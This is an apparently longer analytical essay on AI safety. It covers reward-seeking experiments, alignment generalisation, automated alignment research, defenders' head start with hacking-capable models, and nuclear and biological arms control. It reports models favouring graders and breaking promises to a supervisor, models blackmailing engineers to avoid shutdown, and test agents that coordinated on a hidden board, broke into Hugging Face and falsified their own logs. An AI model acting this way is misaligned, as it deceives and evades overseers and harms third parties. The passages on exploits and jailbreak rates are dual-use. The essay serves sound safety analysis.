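One reason a model might behave well only under observation is how developers train it. In reinforcement learning, a grader (often an automatic one) scores a model's outputs, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The developer wants the model to learn the task, but it may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that. Nobody can see the difference as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

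To separate the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what a model had learned about its grader in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model, each on about 9,000 invented documents, including style guides, news articles and transcripts of company meetings. One copy's documents might indicate that the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. The other copy's documents reverse the preferences. The researchers then asked both copies to write code. If each copy used the marks its own grader supposedly liked, the model was following the grader.

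Both halves of this design are necessary. If the documents had described only the grader's taste, a helpful model might have assumed that users shared it. If the researchers had stated the grader's preference in the instructions, a capable model might have taken this for a test and acted accordingly, as some models did.

The researchers first tried the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly all comparisons, except that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

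They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. Conflicts between parties other than the grader, such as users and leadership, showed little change. In a further experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then could finish its task only by using it. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

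| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The right-hand column shows that the model broke fewer promises late in training than early, and the other column shows that its honesty had come to depend much more on what it had learned about the grader. The right-hand column alone would mislead a developer into thinking the extra training had made the model more honest. A second experiment, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying records, gave a similar pattern.

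These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe any product. The rise was also weaker on some of the coding tasks, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. But they cite signs of the same tendency in newer models. Claude Fable 5, for instance, increasingly reasoned about graders during training without including this in its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues doubt that adding more varied training examples would remove the tendency, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants scores as well as one that shares the developer's aims.

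An AI that had learned to satisfy graders would be most dangerous in the most important work of defence, which is responding to new kinds of attack. Nobody could grade its response until afterwards, and possibly not even then if the AI understood the attack better than its operators did. It might report a success that merely looked convincing. Without a grader, its training would give little indication of what it would do.

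### Whether good behaviour carries over

Developers therefore need alignment training that works in situations it did not cover. The most encouraging evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's researchers had previously put AI models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, and some models had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The new study tested which of several kinds of training would prevent this in older Claude models.

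Training directly on cases like the test raised the test score, but this did not carry over to separate audits of the model's behaviour. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas worked much better. It cut the model's own misbehaviour on one test to about zero, even though the AI did not face the dilemmas itself in the training examples. Documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

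Training an AI on the reasons for good behaviour seems to work better than training it on examples alone. According to the article *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses reduced blackmail from 22 to 15 per cent, while training on the same responses with the ethical reasoning included reduced it to 3 per cent. The article also reports that the advice data worked as well as material resembling the test that had 28 times as many words.

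This finding could also explain the fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent in the sandbox test. If Anthropic trained Mythos 5.2 on scenarios like those in the test, the model may have learned to behave well in those scenarios without becoming more trustworthy elsewhere. A developer can check for this by keeping some tests completely separate from training, but those tests still have to resemble the situation that matters.

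Success on one family of dilemmas may also be unusual. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training fails to carry over. But it is a judgement by people who work on these models, and it suggests that the success Kutasov and colleagues reported was closer to an exception than a rule.

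A protective AI's good behaviour would have to carry over much further, from giving advice or handling fictional dilemmas to holding real power over rival AIs and perhaps governments. Yudkowsky's objection that nobody can rehearse such an act applies here. The experiments weaken it somewhat, because they show that training can affect behaviour in situations quite unlike the examples. They don't show that it can do so reliably enough for an AI whose first failure might be impossible to correct.

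### Using AI to solve alignment first

The director might wait and have weaker AI do the missing research. In the formula for total risk, this would lower *m*, the risk from the protective AI's own misalignment, before anyone used that AI. The AI doing the research could be much less capable than the protective AI and would need no control over hospitals or networks, so the idea isn't circular.

Some of this research is already possible. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents study how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, much as people might one day have to supervise an AI cleverer than themselves. Each method got a score from 0 to 1, where 1 meant the strong model did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. The agents outperformed human researchers and reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost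 of about $18,000, according to Anthropic.

In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic extended the approach to ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open-weight models. The agents found methods that reduced all ten without making the models less capable. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers gave 28 experienced people up to eight hours each on the same problems, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap in safety and the people 20 per cent. The agents could test and revise their methods repeatedly, so people might have done much better with several months. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results.

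Each of these problems had a score, so an agent could try something, check its score and try again. Much of the work needed for a protective AI can't be scored this way. Nobody can measure how an AI would behave with power it has never had, so researchers have to judge which experiments and arguments are worth pursuing.

AI is much worse at that. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked them to choose the better of each pair. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Random guessing would match the model's score about 4 per cent of the time, and the best of several random guessers would match it more often. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November. Two scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

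The sample of 92 pairs is small, and a perfect score may be impossible because human experts also disagree about many such proposals. But METR saw a similar weakness when it gave Mythos 5 an open-ended research task. The model made poor choices about which measures of success to use and which information to put first.

AI's weak judgement limits how much time automation can save. Suppose alignment needs ten years of work, half of it on problems whose solutions can be clearly scored and half on deciding what to study and whether the results are convincing. If AI makes the first half 100 times faster and doesn't help with the second, the work still takes just over five years. A research AI that had learned to please its grader could produce safety proposals that looked better than they were, and the *TASTE* results suggest that other AIs would be poor at noticing.

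Rivals may not give the director five years, because AI that speeds up alignment research can also speed up the development of more powerful AI. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (November 2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

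## What happened when powerful AI was given to defenders first

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each faced a version of the director's choice. Each had an AI that could break into well-protected software and expected other developers to have something similar within months. Neither AI was a superintelligence, and people still decided which flaws to repair. But computer security is the closest real case of someone using a dangerous AI for protection before others could use one to attack.

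Both companies relied on giving defenders a head start. The developer withholds the model, or its most dangerous abilities, from the public and lets selected defenders use it to search their own software for flaws. The defenders try to repair those flaws before attackers obtain a comparable model. Once attackers have one, any remaining flaws are easier to exploit than before.

### The adaptation buffer

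In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer. It begins when the most advanced models gain a dangerous ability, or when it becomes clear that they soon will, and ends when models anyone can obtain have it too. The best model costs more to train each year, but any fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reach. Toner says a task that at first needs a world-class computing cluster often runs on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

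For this reason she opposes trying to permanently prevent dangerous abilities from spreading. Suppose the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could watch the enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would become more invasive and less effective in the same way. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had similarly argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which AI people develop and how it spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

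Toner would lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release and forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. Much of the work she would do in that time, such as teaching power station operators what attacks to expect, needs no powerful AI. She warns that the buffer may still be too short if AI advances very quickly, or if a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

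A buffer protects people only if defenders find and repair a flaw, and users install the repair, before the buffer ends. Suppose an AI finds a flaw on 7 April 2026 in code that both a web browser and a hospital scanner use. People take a month to confirm and report the flaw, and the developer takes two weeks to repair it. The browser's users install the repair within a week, but the hospital updates its scanner only every six months. When a comparable model becomes freely available on 28 August, the scanner may still have the flaw.

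| Step | Web browser | Hospital scanner |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds the flaw | 7 April | 7 April |
| People confirm and report it | 7 May | 7 May |
| Developer publishes a repair | 21 May | 21 May |
| Users install the repair | 28 May | 21 November |
| Time between installation and the comparable model | 3 months to spare | 12 weeks too late |

The two-week repair time is a real average that Anthropic reported for serious flaws its model found. The other delays are invented. A faster AI would help neither group of users much, because nearly all the time passes after the discovery.

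The scanner might be in danger even sooner. By convention, researchers publish the details of a flaw about 45 days after it is fixed, which here would be 5 July. From then on, attackers would not need a powerful AI to find the flaw.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. It judged that such models could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model to selected organisations instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The founding partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, Nvidia, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. The programmer Willison (2026) thought the restriction sounded necessary.

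*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic hadn't trained the model on security tasks. Its security skills came from general training in programming and reasoning. Such abilities are therefore harder to forecast, and a rival could develop them without trying to.

By 22 May, about 50 partners had access and had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. The best evidence that the model itself made a difference comes from Mozilla. It found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security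 flaws in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 projects. These were the results for serious flaws by 22 May:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
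| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Maintainers had repaired 14 per cent of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and about 2 per cent of the nearly 3,900 that Anthropic expected to prove serious. The count was made early and probably missed some unannounced repairs. But Anthropic also acknowledged a shortage of people, and some maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

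Companies repairing their own code did better, even with a weaker AI. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security service used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to repair more than 2,100 flaws. Those flaws may have been less serious on average, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that paid staff with authority to change the code matter at least as much as the strongest model. Anthropic drew a similar lesson. *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes its plan to shift support from finding flaws towards disclosing and repairing them and getting the repairs installed.

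### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI restricted an ability instead of a whole model. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time it had rated any model so high. A model earns that rating if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

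Two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released Astra widely. Ordinary customers could use it for most purposes, but at first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. Other defenders would get access later through the Daybreak Blue programme.

This approach gives the public far more benefit than Anthropic's did, but it depends on the model refusing dangerous requests from everyone else. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests when testers tried to trick it into helping with attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. If each try had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83 per cent chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI also monitors accounts and filters requests, which should stop many such people before their twentieth try.

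OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that some users could review a flagged action and continue, but that the task would stop if it came from software connected directly to the model. A company relying on Astra to fight an attack at night might lose its help halfway through.

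### How long the head start lasted

Defenders' head start ends, at the latest, when a comparable open-weight model appears, because anyone can download it. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index of general ability. An earlier study, *How far behind are open models?*, estimated the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests may be more reliable, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

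The gap in a single skill can close much faster than the average gap suggests. In July the British and American AI institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model was far behind the leading American models at attacking software. A government relying on this result would have expected plenty of time.

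On 14 August another Chinese company, Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of finding known flaws and came just behind them on a test of exploiting flaws. Z.ai also gave defenders a head start, though only two weeks, by holding back the model's parameters while selected security firms worked with it.

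In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. In *a year to fix security*, the programmer jyn agrees with the warning but points out that Anthropic has a commercial reason to warn people about a free competitor. The release of GLM-5.3's parameters was planned for about 20 weeks after the announcement of Glasswing.

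Moonshot then tried to release a strong open-weight model without helping attackers as much. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, while the released version solved 81 per cent. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 per cent, so removing the material cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. One would expect this if attacking software depends mostly on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to improve.

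Even a larger cut would have achieved little on its own. By Moonshot's figures, an open-weight model from its rival DeepSeek scored 85.7 per cent, so attackers already had a better model. People who download Kimi K3.1 Pro can also train it further and may be able to restore what Moonshot left out. Removing attack material would lengthen the buffer noticeably only if nearly every developer did it.

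If open-weight models trail by four to seven months in this skill, one comparable to GPT-6 Astra should appear between January and April 2027. What happened in 2026 is a reason to plan for January.

### Repairs that help attackers

A software fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. Developers often publish the corrected code before users receive the update, and anyone who compares the new code with the old can see what was wrong. Exploiting this "patch gap" used to take expertise that few people had.

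*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on six recent versions of Firefox, giving it only the information that was public when each version came out. For all six, the model built a web page that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited. Each took 12 to 48 hours and about $1,000 in computing, and no provider's safeguards stopped it. The researchers had already spent more than $100,000 on preparation and early tests, so a beginner starting from scratch could not have repeated this for $1,000.

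Firefox was among the best-defended programs in the world by then, since Mozilla had been using Mythos Preview for months. Mozilla's hundreds of repairs probably made attacks harder, and GLM-5.3 had to combine several flaws to succeed. But Firefox was still not safe from a model that anyone could download. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after the researchers had spent about $100,000, though the researchers don't consider this strong evidence that a better attempt would fail too.

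Keeping the code secret offers limited protection. Windows source code is not public, but when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a set of 21 Windows patches, the model turned them into eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which still leaves an attacker with such a model several days to act.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

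While Anthropic's partners were repairing software, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company, Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, using versions with fewer safeguards than its products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face.

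No person told them to do this. Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers by cheating, but they believed an automatic scorer would also check their methods. According to METR, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's scorer did not check their methods, so the attack could not have improved their results.

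Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The people overseeing a protective AI would depend on such records to know what it was doing.

METR's account of how OpenAI's agents behaved is probably right in outline, but the exact numbers are less certain. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their work did not cover what OpenAI's agents later did to OpenAI's own systems.

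OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, during training, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed such messages later that month. The people who dealt with a related fault in early July did not recognize the messages' significance. They rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the message board, and the tests resumed. The agents then created a new board. OpenAI discovered the activity only after a security alert on 19 July, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

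By then Hugging Face had detected and announced the intrusion. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said the attackers had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that it had found no tampering with its public models. When its staff asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack, safeguards that couldn't distinguish a defender studying malicious code from an attacker writing it blocked the requests. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. A few weeks earlier, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Russian-speaking hackers had been discussing how easily they could get the same model to help with attacks.

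OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and paused some training while it improved its security. It then built a test based on the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of the trials, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, though good behaviour in one kind of test may not carry over to other situations.

The incident exposes a weakness in giving defenders a head start. Withholding a model keeps it from outsiders, but the developer still has to run it to learn what it can do, and may do so with fewer safeguards than a version for customers would have. The model mainly responsible for the break-in was one OpenAI had never intended to release.

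### The cost of hurrying

Finding flaws faster forces organisations to install fixes faster, and a rushed fix can break something. In July 2024 CrowdStrike, which later became a Glasswing partner, sent out a faulty update to its security software that crashed Windows computers around the world. The update grounded flights, disrupted banks and hospitals, and affected 8.5 million computers by Microsoft's estimate. AI wasn't the cause, but the case shows how far a bad update can spread. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand.

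Suppose a company installs 40 updates a month and one in 200 causes an outage. If it installs every update immediately, it will have about 2.4 outages a year. If it tests each update for a week first and catches four-fifths of the bad ones, it will have about one outage every two years. But each flaw then stays open for a week after its repair becomes public, and GLM-5.3 needed at most two days. A hospital might reasonably prefer to delay updates for a scanner that isn't connected to the internet and install them immediately for its email.

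### Weaknesses in cryptography

An AI might also find a weakness that ordinary updates cannot fix quickly. For example, an unreleased model might find a mathematical flaw in an algorithm that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and its developer might tell only the US government.

A weak cryptographic algorithm affects every program and device that uses it, not just one program as a browser flaw does, so replacing it may take years. In 2024, for example, the United States published its first standards for cryptography designed to resist quantum computers, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has set a 2035 target for completing the switch. If a weakness lets somebody read encrypted messages, replacing the algorithm will not protect the messages they have already copied.

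Secrecy is reasonable when a defence takes that long, but it leaves most people unable to judge their own risk. It also gives an advantage to whoever learns about the flaw first. The US National Security Agency both protects American networks and breaks other countries' codes, and knowing about the flaw could help it do both. Other governments would have to rely on the US government to tell them. No one could count on the secret lasting, because another developer's model might soon find the same flaw.

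### What the head start achieved

The restricted releases of 2026 gave defenders time, which they used to fix thousands of serious flaws. Nobody knows how many attacks this prevented. British officials saw AI-assisted attacks rise from September, soon after GLM-5.3 became available. The attackers were using known weaknesses that organisations hadn't fixed, and an AI that finds new flaws doesn't help with those.

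This counts partly against the claim that preventing catastrophe requires a powerful AI. The strongest model found flaws in Firefox that a weaker one had missed, so a powerful AI was useful. But the slowest steps were checking reports, writing fixes and installing them, and more staff and simpler updates would have sped these up without a more powerful AI.

The claim that this ability would spread was largely correct. Restricting access delayed the spread by about 20 weeks, and neither Anthropic nor the American government could stop a Chinese company from publishing a comparable model.

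The developers also decided who would be protected. All the founding partners that Anthropic named are American organisations. Choosing them made sense because billions of people use their software and benefit from its repairs. But no public body chose them, and organisations outside the programme had to wait for the repairs that the partners thought worth making. For those 20 weeks, a private company and its partners also had an unmatched ability to break into other people's computers. There is no sign that any of them misused it, but outsiders had to rely mostly on the partners' restraint and Anthropic's supervision.

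For software, there was something like a narrow third path. A developer could use a dangerous AI for defense without causing a catastrophe, because the AI was not powerful enough to cause one easily and people controlled what happened to its findings. But an AI of roughly the same generation, under weaker control, broke into Hugging Face, so the claim that the AI is itself a danger was at least partly true even at this level of capability.

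### Why software may be a poor guide

Because a software fix is information, a company can send it to a billion devices in a day and can usually correct it if it causes problems. A vaccine takes far longer to reach people, and nobody can withdraw it from those who have already had it. Twenty weeks is longer than the international target of 100 days for a vaccine in the next pandemic, but less than half the time the first Covid-19 vaccine took.

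Searching for weaknesses also has a different result in biology than in software. A browser's makers can correct the mistakes an AI finds, but nobody can rewrite the human immune system, so an AI that searches for viruses to which people are vulnerable produces a list of viruses that could be used as weapons. Giving such an AI to defenders first could therefore create new dangers faster than it removed them. Toner's suggestions for biology, such as stockpiles of protective equipment and broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, mostly avoid this problem because they work against many diseases at once. When she wrote, well before Glasswing, she thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun.

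With superintelligence, there may be no buffer. A head start protects people against others who later gain the same ability, but a misaligned superintelligence would be dangerous as soon as the first developer ran it. Toner says her argument doesn't cover this risk. She notes that people have long experience of adapting to powerful tools in the wrong hands, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. After the July break-in, Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and changed its passwords. It could do this because the agents had broken in only to pass a test, and stopped when their runs ended.

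## Historical cases of holding back a dangerous technology

If a head start cannot protect anyone from a misaligned superintelligence, it matters a great deal whether the groups able to build one could agree not to build it, or to build it only under joint control. Either agreement would make the spread claim false for as long as the agreement lasted. Governments and scientists have tried to reach such agreements before, for nuclear weapons and in biology, with mixed results.

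### The offer to share control of the atom

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. A group of experts led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had drafted a plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, for the State Department. They thought inspection alone would fail, because power stations and bombs need much of the same material and equipment. Under their plan, an international Atomic Development Authority would own all uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Any such plant outside the Authority would be illegal, so inspectors would not have to guess a government's intentions.

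The Authority would also do its own research on atomic explosives so that it could recognise secret work on a bomb. This resembles the need claim, except that the protector is an institution rather than an AI. The Authority would spread its plants across many countries so that no country would gain a decisive advantage by seizing the ones within its borders. Forethought's plan for an international AI project, by contrast, would put half the data centres in the United States.

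Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, made it tougher. His speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* reproduces, demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no veto to protect them. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, set out the terms of both plans:

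| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Survey of uranium and other raw materials | Ban on atomic weapons |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | Once international controls are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Punishment of violators | International, with no veto | Under each country's own laws |

The order mattered because each side would have been in danger partway through the other's plan. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium and factories while the United States still had bombs and could back out. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, said the Soviets had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and the plan asked them to give up both first. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed without knowing whether the Soviets were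 secretly building a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals went no further because the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

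Historians disagree about whether a better offer could have succeeded. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), the Soviets were cautiously interested in the earlier report, and Oppenheimer thought the Baruch Plan was "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". But in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which he approved, in November 1946, a proposal for international inspection, but cautions that this doesn't mean he thought agreement was possible or desirable. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were so many reasons for failure that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have been enough.

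One of those reasons was American overconfidence. In 1944 two senior science advisers warned that other countries could catch up within four years, but many officials expected the monopoly to last much longer and saw little reason to share control. Today's leading AI developers are only a few months ahead of their competitors, which should make this mistake harder to repeat.

The United States also considered something close to a pivotal act. Several generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening war. The government didn't attack, partly because the public was tired of war and partly because the country had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and didn't know where to aim them. Zaidi and Dafoe think that better intelligence would have made an attack more likely. A country with a powerful AI might have that intelligence.

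### Keeping the bomb to a few countries

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, had a more modest aim. It let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them for the time being. The other members promised not to acquire any, in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a commitment by the five to pursue disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that members don't divert civilian material to weapons.

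In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) counts nine nuclear-armed countries, with about 12,187 warheads in total. Bleek's *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?* found that 31 countries had at least explored getting nuclear weapons, 17 had started weapons programmes and ten had succeeded. The ten include South Africa, which later dismantled its bombs.

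Several members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty cheated. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, partly at a site that inspectors regularly visited. The inspectors discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Libya bought equipment from a Pakistani-led smuggling network until 2003. In 1992, inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's plutonium records. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Still, CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. Making the material for a bomb takes years and large plants, which gives other countries time to notice.

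Scholars disagree about how much credit the treaty deserves. A country that never wanted a bomb gave up little by joining, so members' good record may partly reflect who joined. Statistical studies have reached different results, and CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* asks whether the data can show the treaty's effect at all. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, because it lacked effective verification and several countries with active weapons programmes stayed out. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, emphasises that the United States and the Soviet Union blocked a supply route to the bomb. American promises to defend allies, and pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes, probably helped too.

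The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons even while threatening each other with annihilation, which is encouraging for AI. But both already had the weapons, and agreeing to keep them from others is much easier than agreeing that neither should have them.

Sharing the benefits of nuclear energy sometimes spread nuclear weapons too. Summerscales notes that India and Pakistan, among others, received peaceful nuclear assistance and later built bombs. The benefits of AI may be easier to share safely, since a country can use a model over the internet without holding its parameters.

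Inspection still carries the risk that worried Stalin. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites since the bombing and cannot verify what happened to Iran's stockpile of nearly weapons-grade uranium. Iran told the IAEA in November 2026 that it could not discuss resuming inspections while under threat of attack. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes a debate about leaving the treaty. Iran had hidden facilities from inspectors long before the bombing, so fear of attack can't be its only reason for secrecy.

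A similar treaty for AI would reduce the danger but leave much of it. In the earlier invented example, cutting the number of groups from twenty to nine would lower the chance of a catastrophe within ten years from about 87 per cent to about 60 per cent.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but the convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The promise seemed a small sacrifice to the United States, which had ended its own offensive programme in 1969 and had nuclear weapons to deter attacks.

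The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly made drugs and vaccines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

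Historians disagree about the Soviet leaders' motives. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their abandoned facilities in 1991. Military ambition and the institutes' own interests may have mattered more than fear of an American program. If fear was part of the reason, inspections might have helped by letting the United States show that it had stopped.

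However, inspections might not have caught the Soviet programme. The equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and staff can clean it before inspectors arrive. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors with exceptional powers took four years to get Iraq to admit that it had produced biological weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the convention, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets.

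### Scientists who held back

Biologists have sometimes paused risky research without a treaty. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, creating recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a relative of human gut bacteria. After colleagues objected, he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments.

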